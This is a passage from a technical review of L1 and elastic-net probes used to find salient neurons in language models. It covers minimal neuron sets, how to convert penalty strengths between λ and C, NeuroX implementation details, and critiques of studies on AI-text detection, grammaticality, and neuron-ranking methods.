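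### How few neurons are enough?

The 2020 work used the ranking to find "minimal sets" of neurons. The procedure trains a probe on all neurons from all layers together, which for BERT means 9,984 hidden-state dimensions. It then ranks the neurons and retrains on the top 1%, then the top 2%, and so on, until the new probe's accuracy is within half a point of the original's.

The table gives the BERT results for four tasks. Semantic tagging labels words with categories such as event or location, and chunking marks where phrases begin and end. CCG supertagging gives each word a category that encodes how the word combines with its neighbours, which is close to parsing the whole sentence.

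| Task | Labels | λ1, λ2 | Neurons kept | Accuracy with all neurons | Accuracy with kept neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 400 | 96.04% | 95.86% |
| Semantic tagging | 73 | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 400 | 92.09% | 92.12% |
| Chunking | 22 | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 95.01% | 94.99% |
| CCG supertagging | 1,272 | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 | 92.16% | 92.36% |

Using 4% of BERT's neurons is enough to tag parts of speech almost as well as using all of them. When accuracy was allowed to drop by two points, 250 neurons were enough. These sets may not be the smallest possible, because the procedure only tries the top neurons from one ranking.

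*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* concludes that syntax needs more neurons than word-level properties, but the tasks it compares also differ in L1 penalty and number of labels. The penalty for CCG supertagging was 100 times weaker than for parts of speech, and a weaker penalty spreads weight over more neurons, which makes the top of the ranking less selective. CCG supertagging also has 1,272 labels, so the first batch of Algorithm 1 could contain up to 1,272 of its 1,500 neurons even if each label contributed only one. The number of labels doesn't alone determine how many neurons a task needs, since chunking has the fewest labels and still needed 1,000. But chunking also had a weaker penalty than the two word-level tasks, which could account for some of the gap between them.

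The study checked whether the probes had memorized words by using control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, selectivity rose from 14.45 points with all neurons to 31.68 with the 400 selected neurons.

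These figures imply a control accuracy of about 82% with all neurons and 64% with the selected ones. The smaller probe memorizes less, but it still learns most of the random tags, so memorization could account for much of its accuracy on the real task. The improvement in selectivity may also not be due to the ranking, since a probe with fewer inputs has fewer weights to memorize with. Choosing 400 neurons at random might have raised selectivity too, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

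### The search across layers

Because the probe covers all layers at once, the ranking also shows which layers the selected neurons come from. Most came from lower layers for parts of speech and semantic tags, and from higher layers for syntax, though in BERT they were spread over the whole network. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* argues that a joint search compares layers more sharply than a separate probe for each layer. In the transformer version of ELMo, separate probes had performed best on parts of speech at layer 1 and almost as well at layers 2 and 3, while the joint probe selected neurons mainly from layer 1.

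The joint probe's sharper result may be less accurate. If several layers contain nearly the same information, separate probes should give them similar scores, while a joint L1 probe may select one layer arbitrarily. Layers 2 and 3 may therefore represent parts of speech almost as well as layer 1, despite the concentration in layer 1.

### What the journal version changed

*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023), the journal version of this work, covers more models and tasks, including RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), multilingual models, and models fine-tuned for tasks such as sentiment classification. It also loosens the tolerance for minimal sets to one point, and the resulting sets contain 5% of neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags, 10% for chunking and 15% for CCG supertagging.

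Its most important addition is a retraining test that uses random neurons and bottom-ranked neurons, in the same number as the minimal set. The first three rows of the table show English models, and the last shows a multilingual version of BERT tested on English.

| Accuracy after retraining (%) | All neurons | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
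| XLNet, part of speech | 96.19 | 96.49 | 95.19 | 91.20 |
| BERT, chunking | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |
| Multilingual BERT, part of speech | 94.48 | 94.60 | 94.55 | 94.48 |

The top neurons score highest in every row, but 499 random BERT neurons come within two points of them. In multilingual BERT, the ranking makes almost no difference. So most of a minimal set's accuracy comes from having several hundred neurons, and choosing them well adds only the last point or two. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that many different sets of neurons carry the same information. Memorization by the new probe would have a similar effect, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

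Fine-tuning sometimes greatly widened the gap between top and bottom neurons. After XLNet had been trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question, a probe on its bottom neurons scored 10.39% on part-of-speech tagging, down from 91.20%, while a probe on its top neurons still scored 94.71%. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning concentrates linguistic information in fewer neurons. But 10.39% is close to what a probe would score by giving every word the same tag. The bottom neurons may have become almost constant, or their activations may have become so small that the probe would need large weights to use them, which the penalty discourages. Standardizing the activations before retraining the probe would help distinguish these cases.

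The journal version also describes the penalty search inconsistently. In the text, the search masks neurons in a trained probe, as in 2020, but in the pseudocode it trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons. The two procedures could choose very different penalties. Masking separated BERT's top and bottom neurons by 73 points, while retraining usually separates them by only a few, so a small loss of accuracy would count for much more in the score under retraining.

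### The NeuroX code and current use

The redesigned toolkit in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) still includes the elastic-net probe, along with L1 and L2 probes and rankings that don't need a probe. Dalvi and colleagues also recommend clustering the neurons and removing redundant ones before training a probe. The latest application of linguistic correlation analysis that Durrani and colleagues cite is a study of speech models that Durrani co-wrote, in a journal volume dated 2024. Some newer studies use simpler selection methods, such as the 2026 work on grammaticality, which keeps every neuron with a non-zero weight in an L1 probe.

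The current NeuroX code differs from the published formula in several ways, though it may not be the code that produced the earlier results. It uses PyTorch's standard cross-entropy loss, which averages over the words in each batch instead of summing. The penalties apply to the weights but not to the constants b.

The 2018 grid suggests that the original software also averaged the loss, because λ1 = 0.1 removes every weight. With a summed loss, this λ1 would be equivalent to less than 10⁻⁶ in the form used here, since it would be divided by the hundreds of thousands of words in the training text. A penalty that weak would let even neurons correlated with a tag only by chance pass the threshold. With an averaged loss, removing every weight at 0.1 is plausible, because a λ1 above 0.5 removes every neuron even when the activations are standardized, and an LSTM's activations vary less than standardized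 ones.

The training function doesn't standardize the activations, and the 2018 and 2020 papers don't mention standardizing them. Without standardization, a neuron with large activations needs less weight to have the same effect on the prediction. The penalty therefore favours it, but it also ranks lower because neurons are ranked by absolute weight.

NeuroX's data-preparation functions can also affect the result by turning a task with many tags into one tag against all others, or by discarding examples until the classes are equally large. Balancing the classes for a rare tag raises the threshold strength λmax, so the same λ1 keeps more neurons for that tag.

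The code computes the L2 term as λ2·L, where L is the square root of the sum of squared weights over the whole weight matrix, instead of the usual λ2·L². According to the documentation, this makes no difference because λ2 can be rescaled. Any solution with one form is also a solution with the other, but generally at a different value of λ2. The slope with respect to a weight w is λ2·w/L for the unsquared term and 2λ2·w for the squared term, so the unsquared λ2 acts like a squared penalty of λ2/(2L). With L = 20, a setting of 0.01 acts like 0.00025.

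The unsquared term can also set all the weights to zero at once, because its slope doesn't vanish as they approach zero together. In the 2018 grid, λ2 = 1 gave 14.30% even with no L1 penalty. This fits an unsquared term, though a squared one might also have shrunk the weights so much that the constants determined every prediction.

NeuroX trains the probe with Adam, by default for ten passes through the data, and adds the L1 term to the loss. Training this way doesn't make any weights exactly zero, so the method can't select neurons by keeping those with non-zero weights. It has to rank them and apply a cut-off.

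### Does the L2 term group correlated neurons?

Dalvi and colleagues expected the L2 term to keep whole groups of correlated neurons. At λ2 = 10⁻⁵, the term is probably too weak to do this, and any even spread of weight across such a group is more likely to come from the training procedure. This is an inference, because Dalvi and colleagues don't report how similar the weights of correlated neurons were.

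At this penalty strength, the grouping theorem's bound is too loose to be useful. For a logistic probe, it allows the weights of two standardized neurons with a correlation of 0.99 to differ by about 7,000.

The earlier formula for two neurons with squared loss suggests that the effect is small, although the loose bound doesn't prove it. In that formula, the difference between the neurons' weights is inversely proportional to 1 − r + 2λ2, where r is the correlation between the neurons. At r = 0.95, the L2 term changes the denominator from 0.05 to 0.05002. The L2 term matters more with logistic loss and small activations, because both shrink the 1 − r part. But even if they shrank it to 1/200 of its size, the L2 term would reduce the difference between the weights by only about 7%.

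The 2020 part-of-speech probe for BERT used λ2 = 0.01. If the code squared the L2 term, the same formula gives a reduction of 29% at a correlation of 0.95 and 67% at 0.99, so the term may have grouped some near-duplicate neurons. It can hardly have mattered for CCG supertagging, where λ2 was 10⁻⁶.

Gradient descent spreads weight across identical neurons even without an L2 term, because they get identical gradients from the loss. The loss therefore moves their weights by the same amount at every step, and any difference between the starting values remains. Adam also preserves the difference, because it computes each weight's step from that weight's past gradients. PyTorch's default starting weights for 2,000 inputs lie between about −0.022 and 0.022, so the weights of two identical neurons would start and stay within 0.045 of each other.

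Near-duplicates drift apart only slowly. Take the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with the label. With squared loss, no penalty, weights that start at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent gives:

| Steps | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Variance in the label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 79.7% |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 80.8% |
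| 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 81.0% |

The sum of the two weights converges at a rate proportional to 1 + r, and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − r, which is 39 times slower. After 20 steps, the probe predicts almost as well as it ever will, but the weights are still nearly equal. The exact solution would have a difference that small only if λ2 were about 0.24, which is 24,000 times the value used in 2018.

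A probe that stops after ten passes may therefore give similar weights to correlated neurons whatever the value of λ2. It may also keep several of them, even though the L1 penalty usually keeps only one, because that tendency is a property of the exact minimum, which a short run may not reach. One could test this by training the probe twice from the same starting weights, once with λ2 = 0 and once with λ2 = 10⁻⁵, and comparing the weights of the most highly correlated neurons.

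## How is the penalty strength set in practice?

Researchers usually choose a target, such as how many neurons to keep, how much accuracy to give up, or how similar the selected sets from repeated fits should be, and then look for a λ1 or C that achieves it. Some use the software's default. Copying a value from another study is unsafe because the same number can be a strong penalty in one setup and almost none in another, depending on whether the loss is a sum or a mean, how many examples there are, and how much each neuron's activation varies.

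### Converting between λ and C

A fixed λ is a weaker penalty on a larger dataset if the loss is summed rather than averaged. The same is true of C, the setting that the Python library scikit-learn uses instead of λ. The documentation in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear model.LogisticRegression* defines C as the inverse of the regularization strength, with a default of 1.0. The library multiplies the summed loss by C and then adds the penalty. Dividing everything by C·n, where n is the number of training examples, gives the mean-loss form used here, with

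λ1 = 1/(C·n)

Doubling the training data at the same C therefore halves λ1. The table converts the common forms.

| Form of the objective | λ1 | λ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss, L1 strength a, L2 strength b | a/n | b/n |
| scikit-learn, L1 penalty | 1/(C·n) | 0 |
| scikit-learn, elastic net with L1 share ρ | ρ/(C·n) | (1 − ρ)/(2·C·n) |
| glmnet, strength λ and L1 share α | α·λ | (1 − α)·λ/2 |

The elastic net is easier to tune in the forms with an L1 share, because a researcher can fix the share and search only over the penalty strength.

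Scikit-learn is also changing these settings. Version 1.8 deprecates the setting that selects the type of penalty, and users now set the L1 share instead. The share defaults to 0, a pure L2 penalty, so a script that stops naming the penalty and doesn't set the share will keep every neuron. The development version also deprecates C, from version 1.10, in favour of alpha, which equals 1/C. Dividing this alpha by n gives λ1. In a GitHub discussion, the library's developers considered using the same parametrization for all its linear models.

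A published formula doesn't always show whether a study averaged or summed the loss. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives a formula with a mean loss and tries L2 strengths from 0.25 to 32 on nearly 80,000 training sentences. If its software sums the loss instead, those penalties are nearly 80,000 times weaker than the formula implies.

### The scale of the neurons

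Even the same λ1 and the same n don't give the same penalty if the neurons have different scales. Suppose the classes are balanced and all the weights are zero. A neuron with standard deviation s and correlation r with the label passes the threshold if

½·s·|r| > λ1

A neuron with a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of 0.1 passes at the same λ1 as a neuron with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4.

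Standardizing the neurons removes this difference, and each weight then measures the effect of a change of one standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training examples only.

### A worked case: detecting AI-written text

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports k and the overlap between selected sets for 36 combinations of C and sample size. Its probes distinguish human text from text generated by GPT-4, GPT-2, MPT-30B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-Chat and Cohere's Command model. Their inputs are the hidden states of the opening [CLS] token from all 12 layers of BERT-base, a total of 9,216 neurons.

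For each generator, the main experiment uses 7,500 texts, half of them human. It splits them into five parts and trains an L1 logistic probe on the standardized neurons, using four parts at a time. Three random splits give 15 fits per generator. A separate probe with an L2 penalty uses all 9,216 neurons and is the detector in later tests.

The main fits use C = 0.005 on 6,000 training texts, so λ1 is 1/30, or about 0.033. (The paper prints the L1 term with an extra factor of ½, which would halve this value. The solver it used, liblinear, has that factor only in its L2 form.)

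The study chose C and the sample size N from a grid. For each combination, it fitted the L1 probe to 15 draws of N texts and computed the average Jaccard overlap between the selected sets. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4. The λ1 column assumes that each fit used all N texts. The last column is the average share of texts that two random draws from a pool of 9,996 would have in common.

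| C | N | λ1 | Mean k | Jaccard overlap | Texts in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 500 | 0.4 | 0 | none selected | 5% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.43 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.51 | 20% |
| 0.002 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 28 | 0.69 | 50% |
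| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 88 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 97 | 0.60 | 50% |

The number of selected neurons, k, depends on the product C·N, as the conversion formula predicts. C varies tenfold among the four rows with λ1 = 0.1, but k is always 28 or 29. For the other five generators, k varies by at most seven neurons across the same four combinations. The values of k agree less closely at weaker penalties, as the last two rows show.

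The main fits follow the same rule. At C = 0.005 and N = 7,500, the grid gives 80 neurons for GPT-4, while the main fits average 74. The penalty is slightly stronger in the main fits because they train on only 6,000 texts, with a fifth of the texts held out for testing.

The formula also explains why the probe selects nothing at C = 0.005 and N = 500. For balanced classes, it selects no neurons when λ1 exceeds half the largest correlation between a neuron and the label. These settings give λ1 = 0.4, so a neuron would need a correlation of 0.8 to be selected, and no BERT neuron reaches that for any of the six generators. At λ1 = 0.25, the probe selects nothing for GPT-2 and Cohere, and an average of one to three neurons for the others. At 0.2, it selects some for all six. The largest correlation between a neuron and the label is therefore about 0.4 to 0.5 for GPT-2 and Cohere, and somewhat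 higher for the rest.

A researcher who compared only C across the study's experiments could misjudge the strength of the penalty. In one test, the study selects neurons using all but one family of generators, then tests them on the held-out family. It describes C = 0.001 as tighter regularization for this larger dataset. But with 7 to 10 generators in the training pool and up to 5,000 texts from each, λ1 is between about 0.02 and 0.036, so the penalty is about as strong as in the main fits, or weaker.

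The selected sets in this test are also larger. With 7 training generators, 91 neurons recur in at least 80% of fits, compared with 106 to 119 with 9 generators and 125 with 10. The weaker penalty would explain the increase, though a more varied set of generators may also need more neurons.

### Choosing the penalty by stability

The study chose the C and N that gave the highest overlap for the least stable generator, provided that each draw selected at least 50 neurons. Without that minimum, the rule would favour very strong penalties, because the study scores the overlap between two empty sets as 1.0. Small sets also score highly. At N = 7,500, the overlap is 0.81 to 0.93 at C = 0.001, which selects 13 to 22 neurons, and 0.68 to 0.75 at C = 0.005, which selects 78 to 103.

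The minimum of 50 neurons therefore determined the penalty. C = 0.005 is the strongest penalty in the grid that meets this minimum, and a minimum of 30 would have led to C = 0.002. The paper uses the minimum because its later experiments needed enough neurons to work with.

At a fixed k, overlap rises with sample size, from 0.25 to 0.69 across the four GPT-4 rows with 28 or 29 neurons. More data makes the choice between correlated neurons more stable, but part of the increase comes from drawing samples from a limited pool of texts. Two random draws of 500 texts share about 25, while two draws of 7,500 share about 5,600, or 75% of each draw. Fits to mostly the same texts tend to select the same neurons, whether or not fits to new texts would also select them.

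The grid shows signs of this effect. At C = 0.05, going from 5,000 to 7,500 texts adds 0.12 to 0.16 to the overlap, more than any earlier step for each of the six generators. If extra data were the only cause, the gains should shrink as N grows.

The same problem affects the main result, an average overlap of 0.67 to 0.76 between the 15 fits for each generator. This is far above the 0.003 to 0.005 expected from random sets of the same size. But any two of the training sets share about 75% to 80% of their texts, so the overlap measures how much the selection changes when 20% to 25% of the texts are replaced. A fairer test would compare selections from samples with no texts in common, and the pool is large enough for two such samples of 4,998 texts each.

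### What the selected neurons can do

The study calls a neuron stable if at least 12 of the 15 fits select it. Each generator has 45 to 62 stable neurons, out of 91 to 146 selected in at least one fit. The table compares four tests of these sets, with accuracy in percent.

| Generator | Stable neurons | Full probe | New probe on stable neurons | Full probe, all other neurons at their mean | Points lost with selected neurons at their mean |
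|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 60 | 95.9 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 0.11 |
| MPT | 52 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.7 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 45 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 48 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 62 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 1.06 |

A new probe trained on only the stable neurons scores 86.5% to 97.2%, which is 1.6 to 4.6 points below the full probe. Yet for five of the six generators, the full probe loses at most 0.11 points when each fit's own selected neurons (53 to 92 of them) are fixed at their training averages. These neurons contain enough information for detection, but thousands of others contain it too. The full probe can use these other neurons because its L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons.

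At this penalty, a probe therefore needs about 50 neurons (k ≈ 50), but many more carry the signal. Cohere is a partial exception, with a loss of 1.06 points compared with 0.06 for random neurons. The full probe was also least accurate on Cohere to begin with.

The accuracy on stable neurons doesn't show how much the selection helped, because the study gives no accuracy for the same number of random neurons. The comparison matters because random BERT neurons did well in Fan and colleagues' part-of-speech test. The figures may also be slightly too high. Each text was in the training data for 12 of the 15 fits that determined the stable set, so the selection partly relied on the test texts.

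### Patching the probe's inputs

The study also tests the selected neurons by patching, which here means replacing their activations on a human text with those from an AI text of the same genre. The full probe then classifies 1.07% to 8.15% of human texts differently, depending on the generator, which is 10 to 16 times the rate for random neuron sets of the same size. Patching in the other direction changes the classification of 0.65% to 5.74% of AI texts, 7 to 12 times the random rate.

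The rates are low because the patch changes fewer than 1% of the probe's inputs, but it can still have a large effect on a single text. In one example, replacing 62 activations of a human news article with those of a Cohere article raised the probe's estimate that the text was AI-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. Patching more neurons also flips more texts. For GPT-4, patching the top five neurons flips 0.09% of human texts, and patching the whole set flips 1.23%.

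These results measure the probe's behaviour, not BERT's, although the paper describes them as causal. The study edits BERT's cached activations, which are the probe's input, and doesn't run BERT again, so changing a neuron in layer 1 has no effect on layers 2 to 12. Because the probe is linear, its score changes by the sum, over the patched neurons, of each neuron's weight times the change in its activation. Testing whether BERT uses these neurons would require changing them while BERT runs and measuring its own output, such as its predictions of missing words.

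Random neurons are also a weak control. The L1 probe selects neurons whose activations help separate human from AI text, while the activations of most random neurons differ little between the two. A better control would be a set of unselected neurons that correlate equally strongly with the label, which could show whether the neurons L1 selects are special.

### Differences between the generators

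The stable sets differ greatly between generators. Their average pairwise overlap is 0.073, and GPT-4's set shares no neurons with GPT-2's or MPT's. An L1 probe can select different members of a group of correlated neurons for different datasets, so these differences don't prove that BERT represents the generators differently.

The selected neurons transfer to some extent. When the study leaves out a family of generators, selects neurons on the others and trains a new probe on those neurons, the probe correctly classifies 76.3% to 93.7% of the unseen family's texts, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for a probe on all the neurons.

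The sets also differ in which layers their neurons come from. For the four generators trained to follow instructions, 30% to 36% of stable neurons are in BERT's last layer, compared with 13.3% for GPT-2 and 3.8% for MPT, neither of which had that training. The paper suggests that instruction training leaves a trace that the last layer picks up, but calls this a working hypothesis because the comparison includes only two generators without such training. The choice of layer may also be partly arbitrary, because neighbouring layers contain near-duplicate neurons.

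Simple features of the text explain only part of what these neurons respond to. Among each generator's ten highest-weight stable neurons, the strongest correlation with a measure such as average word length is between 0.41 and 0.54 in absolute value.

### Searching for a target k

A more direct method is to choose k first and adjust λ1 until the probe selects that many neurons. The search starts with one λ1 that selects too few neurons and another that selects too many, then repeatedly tries a value between them. This usually works, although the number of selected neurons doesn't always rise steadily as λ1 falls.

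*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* adjusts λ1 this way. It tests whether language models represent grammaticality separately from how likely a sentence is. The study uses 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with ungrammatical versions made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. It trains probes on the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

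On BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that test specific rules of English grammar, L2 probes on the best layer reach an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79. AUC here is the probability that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. The models' own probabilities, adjusted for sentence length, reach only 0.58 to 0.62. The probes are worse than the probabilities at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that the probes respond more to grammar than to meaning.

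To see whether a few neurons are enough, the study runs this search on all layers together, with four targets from 0.01% to 0.5% of the hidden-state dimensions. It then refits on the selected neurons and, for comparison, trains L2 probes on 30 random sets of the same size.

The targets range from about 4 to 160 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and from about 16 to 750 in Gemma-2-9B. The search can take many fits because it only accepts a k within 5% of the target, which means an exact match for targets below 20. Selecting the neurons took about 8 hours, more than half the computing time for all the probes.

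The selected neurons work well even at the smallest k. Random neurons also perform well above chance, and the gap between the two is largest when k is small. The paper concludes that information about grammar is spread across most layers, but that a small group of neurons carries a disproportionate share of it. The benefit of selection depends on k, because a random set of several hundred neurons already contains much of the information, as Durrani and colleagues also found for parts of speech in BERT. A study that reports only one k can therefore make selection look more or less important than it is.

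Fixing k makes selected sets comparable in size across models, but the selection can still depend on the scale of the inputs. The selected neurons are spread over many layers, with a high concentration in the last one. The paper describes standardizing the inputs for its single-layer L2 probes, but not for the L1 probe. If the L1 inputs were not standardized, the penalty would favour layers with larger activations. Hidden-state values in transformers often grow with depth, so the penalty could then account for part of the concentration in the last layer.

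### Accepting a set loss of accuracy

A researcher can decide how much accuracy to give up, instead of choosing k, and take the strongest penalty that stays within that limit. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) did this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* for networks already trained on tasks such as classifying images or detecting toxic comments. They replaced each network's final layer with an elastic-net classifier on standardized inputs, computed the regularization path, and chose the sparsest classifier whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

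For ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 classes, about 20 of the 2,048 features were enough for each class. Accuracy on the test images fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. The change was sometimes larger on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on a ten-class set of scenes, while a detector of insulting comments improved by 4.4 points.

Their results for a BERT sentiment classifier show how much the penalty changes the meaning of the weights. The table gives accuracy on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, where guessing is about 50% accurate.

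| Features used (accuracy, %) | Original final layer | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.51 | 90.37 |
| Five with the largest weights | 53.10 | 90.37 |
| All except those five | 91.28 | 50.92 |

In the original layer, the five features with the largest weights are almost useless by themselves, and removing them barely lowers the score, to 91.28%. The sparse layer relies entirely on five features, but the original layer's result shows that others also carry information about sentiment. BERT's training on this task may have made that information easier to read from a few features, so a frozen general-purpose model could need more.

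Unlike a fixed target, an accuracy limit adapts k to the property. But when many neurons carry the same information, accuracy changes slowly with k, so a small change in the limit can change k a lot. In Durrani and colleagues' part-of-speech test on BERT, loosening the limit from half a point to two points cut k from 400 to 250.

### Leaving C at 1.0

Some studies don't tune the penalty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, looked for neurons associated with repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and with sycophancy, where it agrees with a user's mistaken belief. They examined 23 models and used scikit-learn's default of C = 1.0 in all 366 of their L1 probes.

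Their inputs measure how much each feed-forward neuron contributes to its layer's output. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 such neurons. They didn't standardize these inputs before training, and they warn that the selection may depend on the neurons' relative scales.

The number of neurons with non-zero weight varied widely at the same C:

| Probe | Positive weights | Negative weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
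| Repetition | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Sycophancy | 92 | 57 | 149 |
| Repetition, with sparse-autoencoder features | 218 | 556 | 774 |

Sparse-autoencoder features come from a second network trained to re-express the activations, so the last row doesn't count neurons. The standard procedure keeps only positive weights, which gives 92 neurons for sycophancy instead of 149.

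The sycophancy probe for Llama-3.1-8B had 10,708 training examples, so λ1 was about 0.00009. With about a quarter of the examples positive, a standardized neuron would pass the threshold when all weights are zero if its correlation with the label exceeded about 0.0002. Chance correlations in a sample this size are typically around 0.01, so nearly every neuron would pass. The probe selected only 149 neurons, probably because the unscaled inputs are small. A neuron whose contribution has a standard deviation of 0.001 would need a correlation of about 0.2 to pass. The solver may also have stopped before reaching the exact minimum.

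Leaving these inputs unscaled is easier to defend than leaving raw activations unscaled, because the inputs measure contributions to a layer's output. The penalty then favours neurons whose contributions vary more, which a researcher might want. But the effective penalty also depends on the units, so C = 1.0 doesn't show how strong it is.

This makes it hard to compare k across behaviours or models. Wang and colleagues found 20 to 61 positive-weight neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy, and concluded that sycophancy involves a broader set. The difference could be real, but it could also come from the number of examples or the spread of the inputs. Even within sycophancy, some models had 10,708 training examples and others 13,356, so the same C gave some models a 25% larger λ1 than others. Comparing accuracy at several fixed values of k would avoid this problem.

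## Do these probes choose better neurons than other methods?

For predicting a property, penalized probes choose slightly better neurons than simpler methods do, but the advantage disappears for lists of one or two neurons. For finding neurons that the network uses, ranking them by the difference between their average activations for each class seems to work at least as well, though the main test is biased toward that ranking. Researchers have no list of correct neurons to check a method against, so every comparison needs a substitute, which can favour one method.

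### Why probe accuracy can mislead

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a new probe on its top k neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* points out that this accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the ranking, so it can be high for badly chosen neurons if the classifier is strong, or low for good ones if it is weak.

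The test may also favour rankings from the same kind of probe as the one used for testing. Fan and colleagues trained an unpenalized linear classifier on the top 30 BERT neurons for each part of speech. Its accuracy was 95% on neurons from a ridge probe, 93% on neurons from a lasso probe, 92% on neurons ranked by class means and 81% on random neurons. They take this as a sign of bias because ridge and lasso probes are also linear classifiers, but the figures would look the same if the two probes had chosen better neurons.

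Antverg and Belinkov test each ranking with two different classifiers, so that at least one of them was not used to produce it.

### Three rankings and two classifiers

Antverg and Belinkov studied hidden-state dimensions in multilingual BERT and in XLM-R, another multilingual model. They took layers 2, 7 and 12 separately, each with 768 neurons, and predicted 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model. They compared three rankings:

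- The elastic-net ranking sorts neurons by their mean absolute weight across labels. Antverg and Belinkov used this instead of Algorithm 1, the merging procedure in linguistic correlation analysis, because it gave better results in early experiments.
- The Gaussian ranking comes from a probe by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. It adds one neuron at a time, always the one that most improves the probe's predictions. The distribution for any subset of neurons follows from the full one, so the probe needs training only once.
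- The class-mean ranking, which they call Probeless, takes a neuron's mean activation for each label and adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of labels.

They tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, and also tried the rankings in reverse and in random order. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate on random or even reverse-ranked neurons than the linear classifier was on its own top neurons, and sometimes the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one.

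Memorization explains some of the Gaussian classifier's wins. The Gaussian classifier had lower selectivity than the linear classifier, except with small sets of neurons. It also won on most part-of-speech tasks, where memorizing common function words helps a lot. It failed where few informative neurons had normally distributed activations.

When each classifier used its own ranking, the Gaussian classifier did significantly better with 10 and 50 neurons, and the elastic-net classifier did significantly better with 150. Using the same linear classifier for every ranking gives a cleaner comparison of the rankings. That classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking when it used few neurons, and with its own elastic-net ranking when it used more. The class-mean ranking usually did worse than both.

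For small k, the elastic-net ranking is not the best choice, even for a linear classifier. One likely reason is that its weights come from a fit to all 768 neurons. The ten neurons with the largest weights are useful alongside the other 758, but they may not be the best ten on their own. The Gaussian procedure builds small sets directly. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that it falls behind at larger k because it considers only a fraction of the possible larger sets and misses informative neurons whose activations are not normally distributed.

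### What a penalized probe adds to class means

The class-mean ranking and the lasso start from the same quantity. Take a logistic probe for a property with two values, and let π be the share of positive examples. When all weights are zero, the probe gives every example the probability π, so

g_j = mean of z_j·(y − π) = π(1 − π)·(m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are neuron j's mean activations on positive and negative examples. The first neuron to enter the lasso is the one with the largest |g_j|, which is also the first neuron in the class-mean ranking.

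The lasso and the class-mean ranking select increasingly different neurons as the penalty weakens, because the lasso's next choice depends on the neurons it has already selected. The class-mean ranking scores each neuron separately, so it would list ten copies of a good neuron one after another.

### Does the model use the neurons?

A neuron can encode a property that the model never reads from it. To look for neurons that the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons inside the model, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model produced. They tested number and tense in English, Spanish and French, and gender in Spanish and French. They left the input words unmasked, so the unmodified model only had to reproduce each word.

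Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In most combinations, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be set to zero without changing the output. When the output did change, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation instead of another form of the same word. In some cases, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing those at the top.

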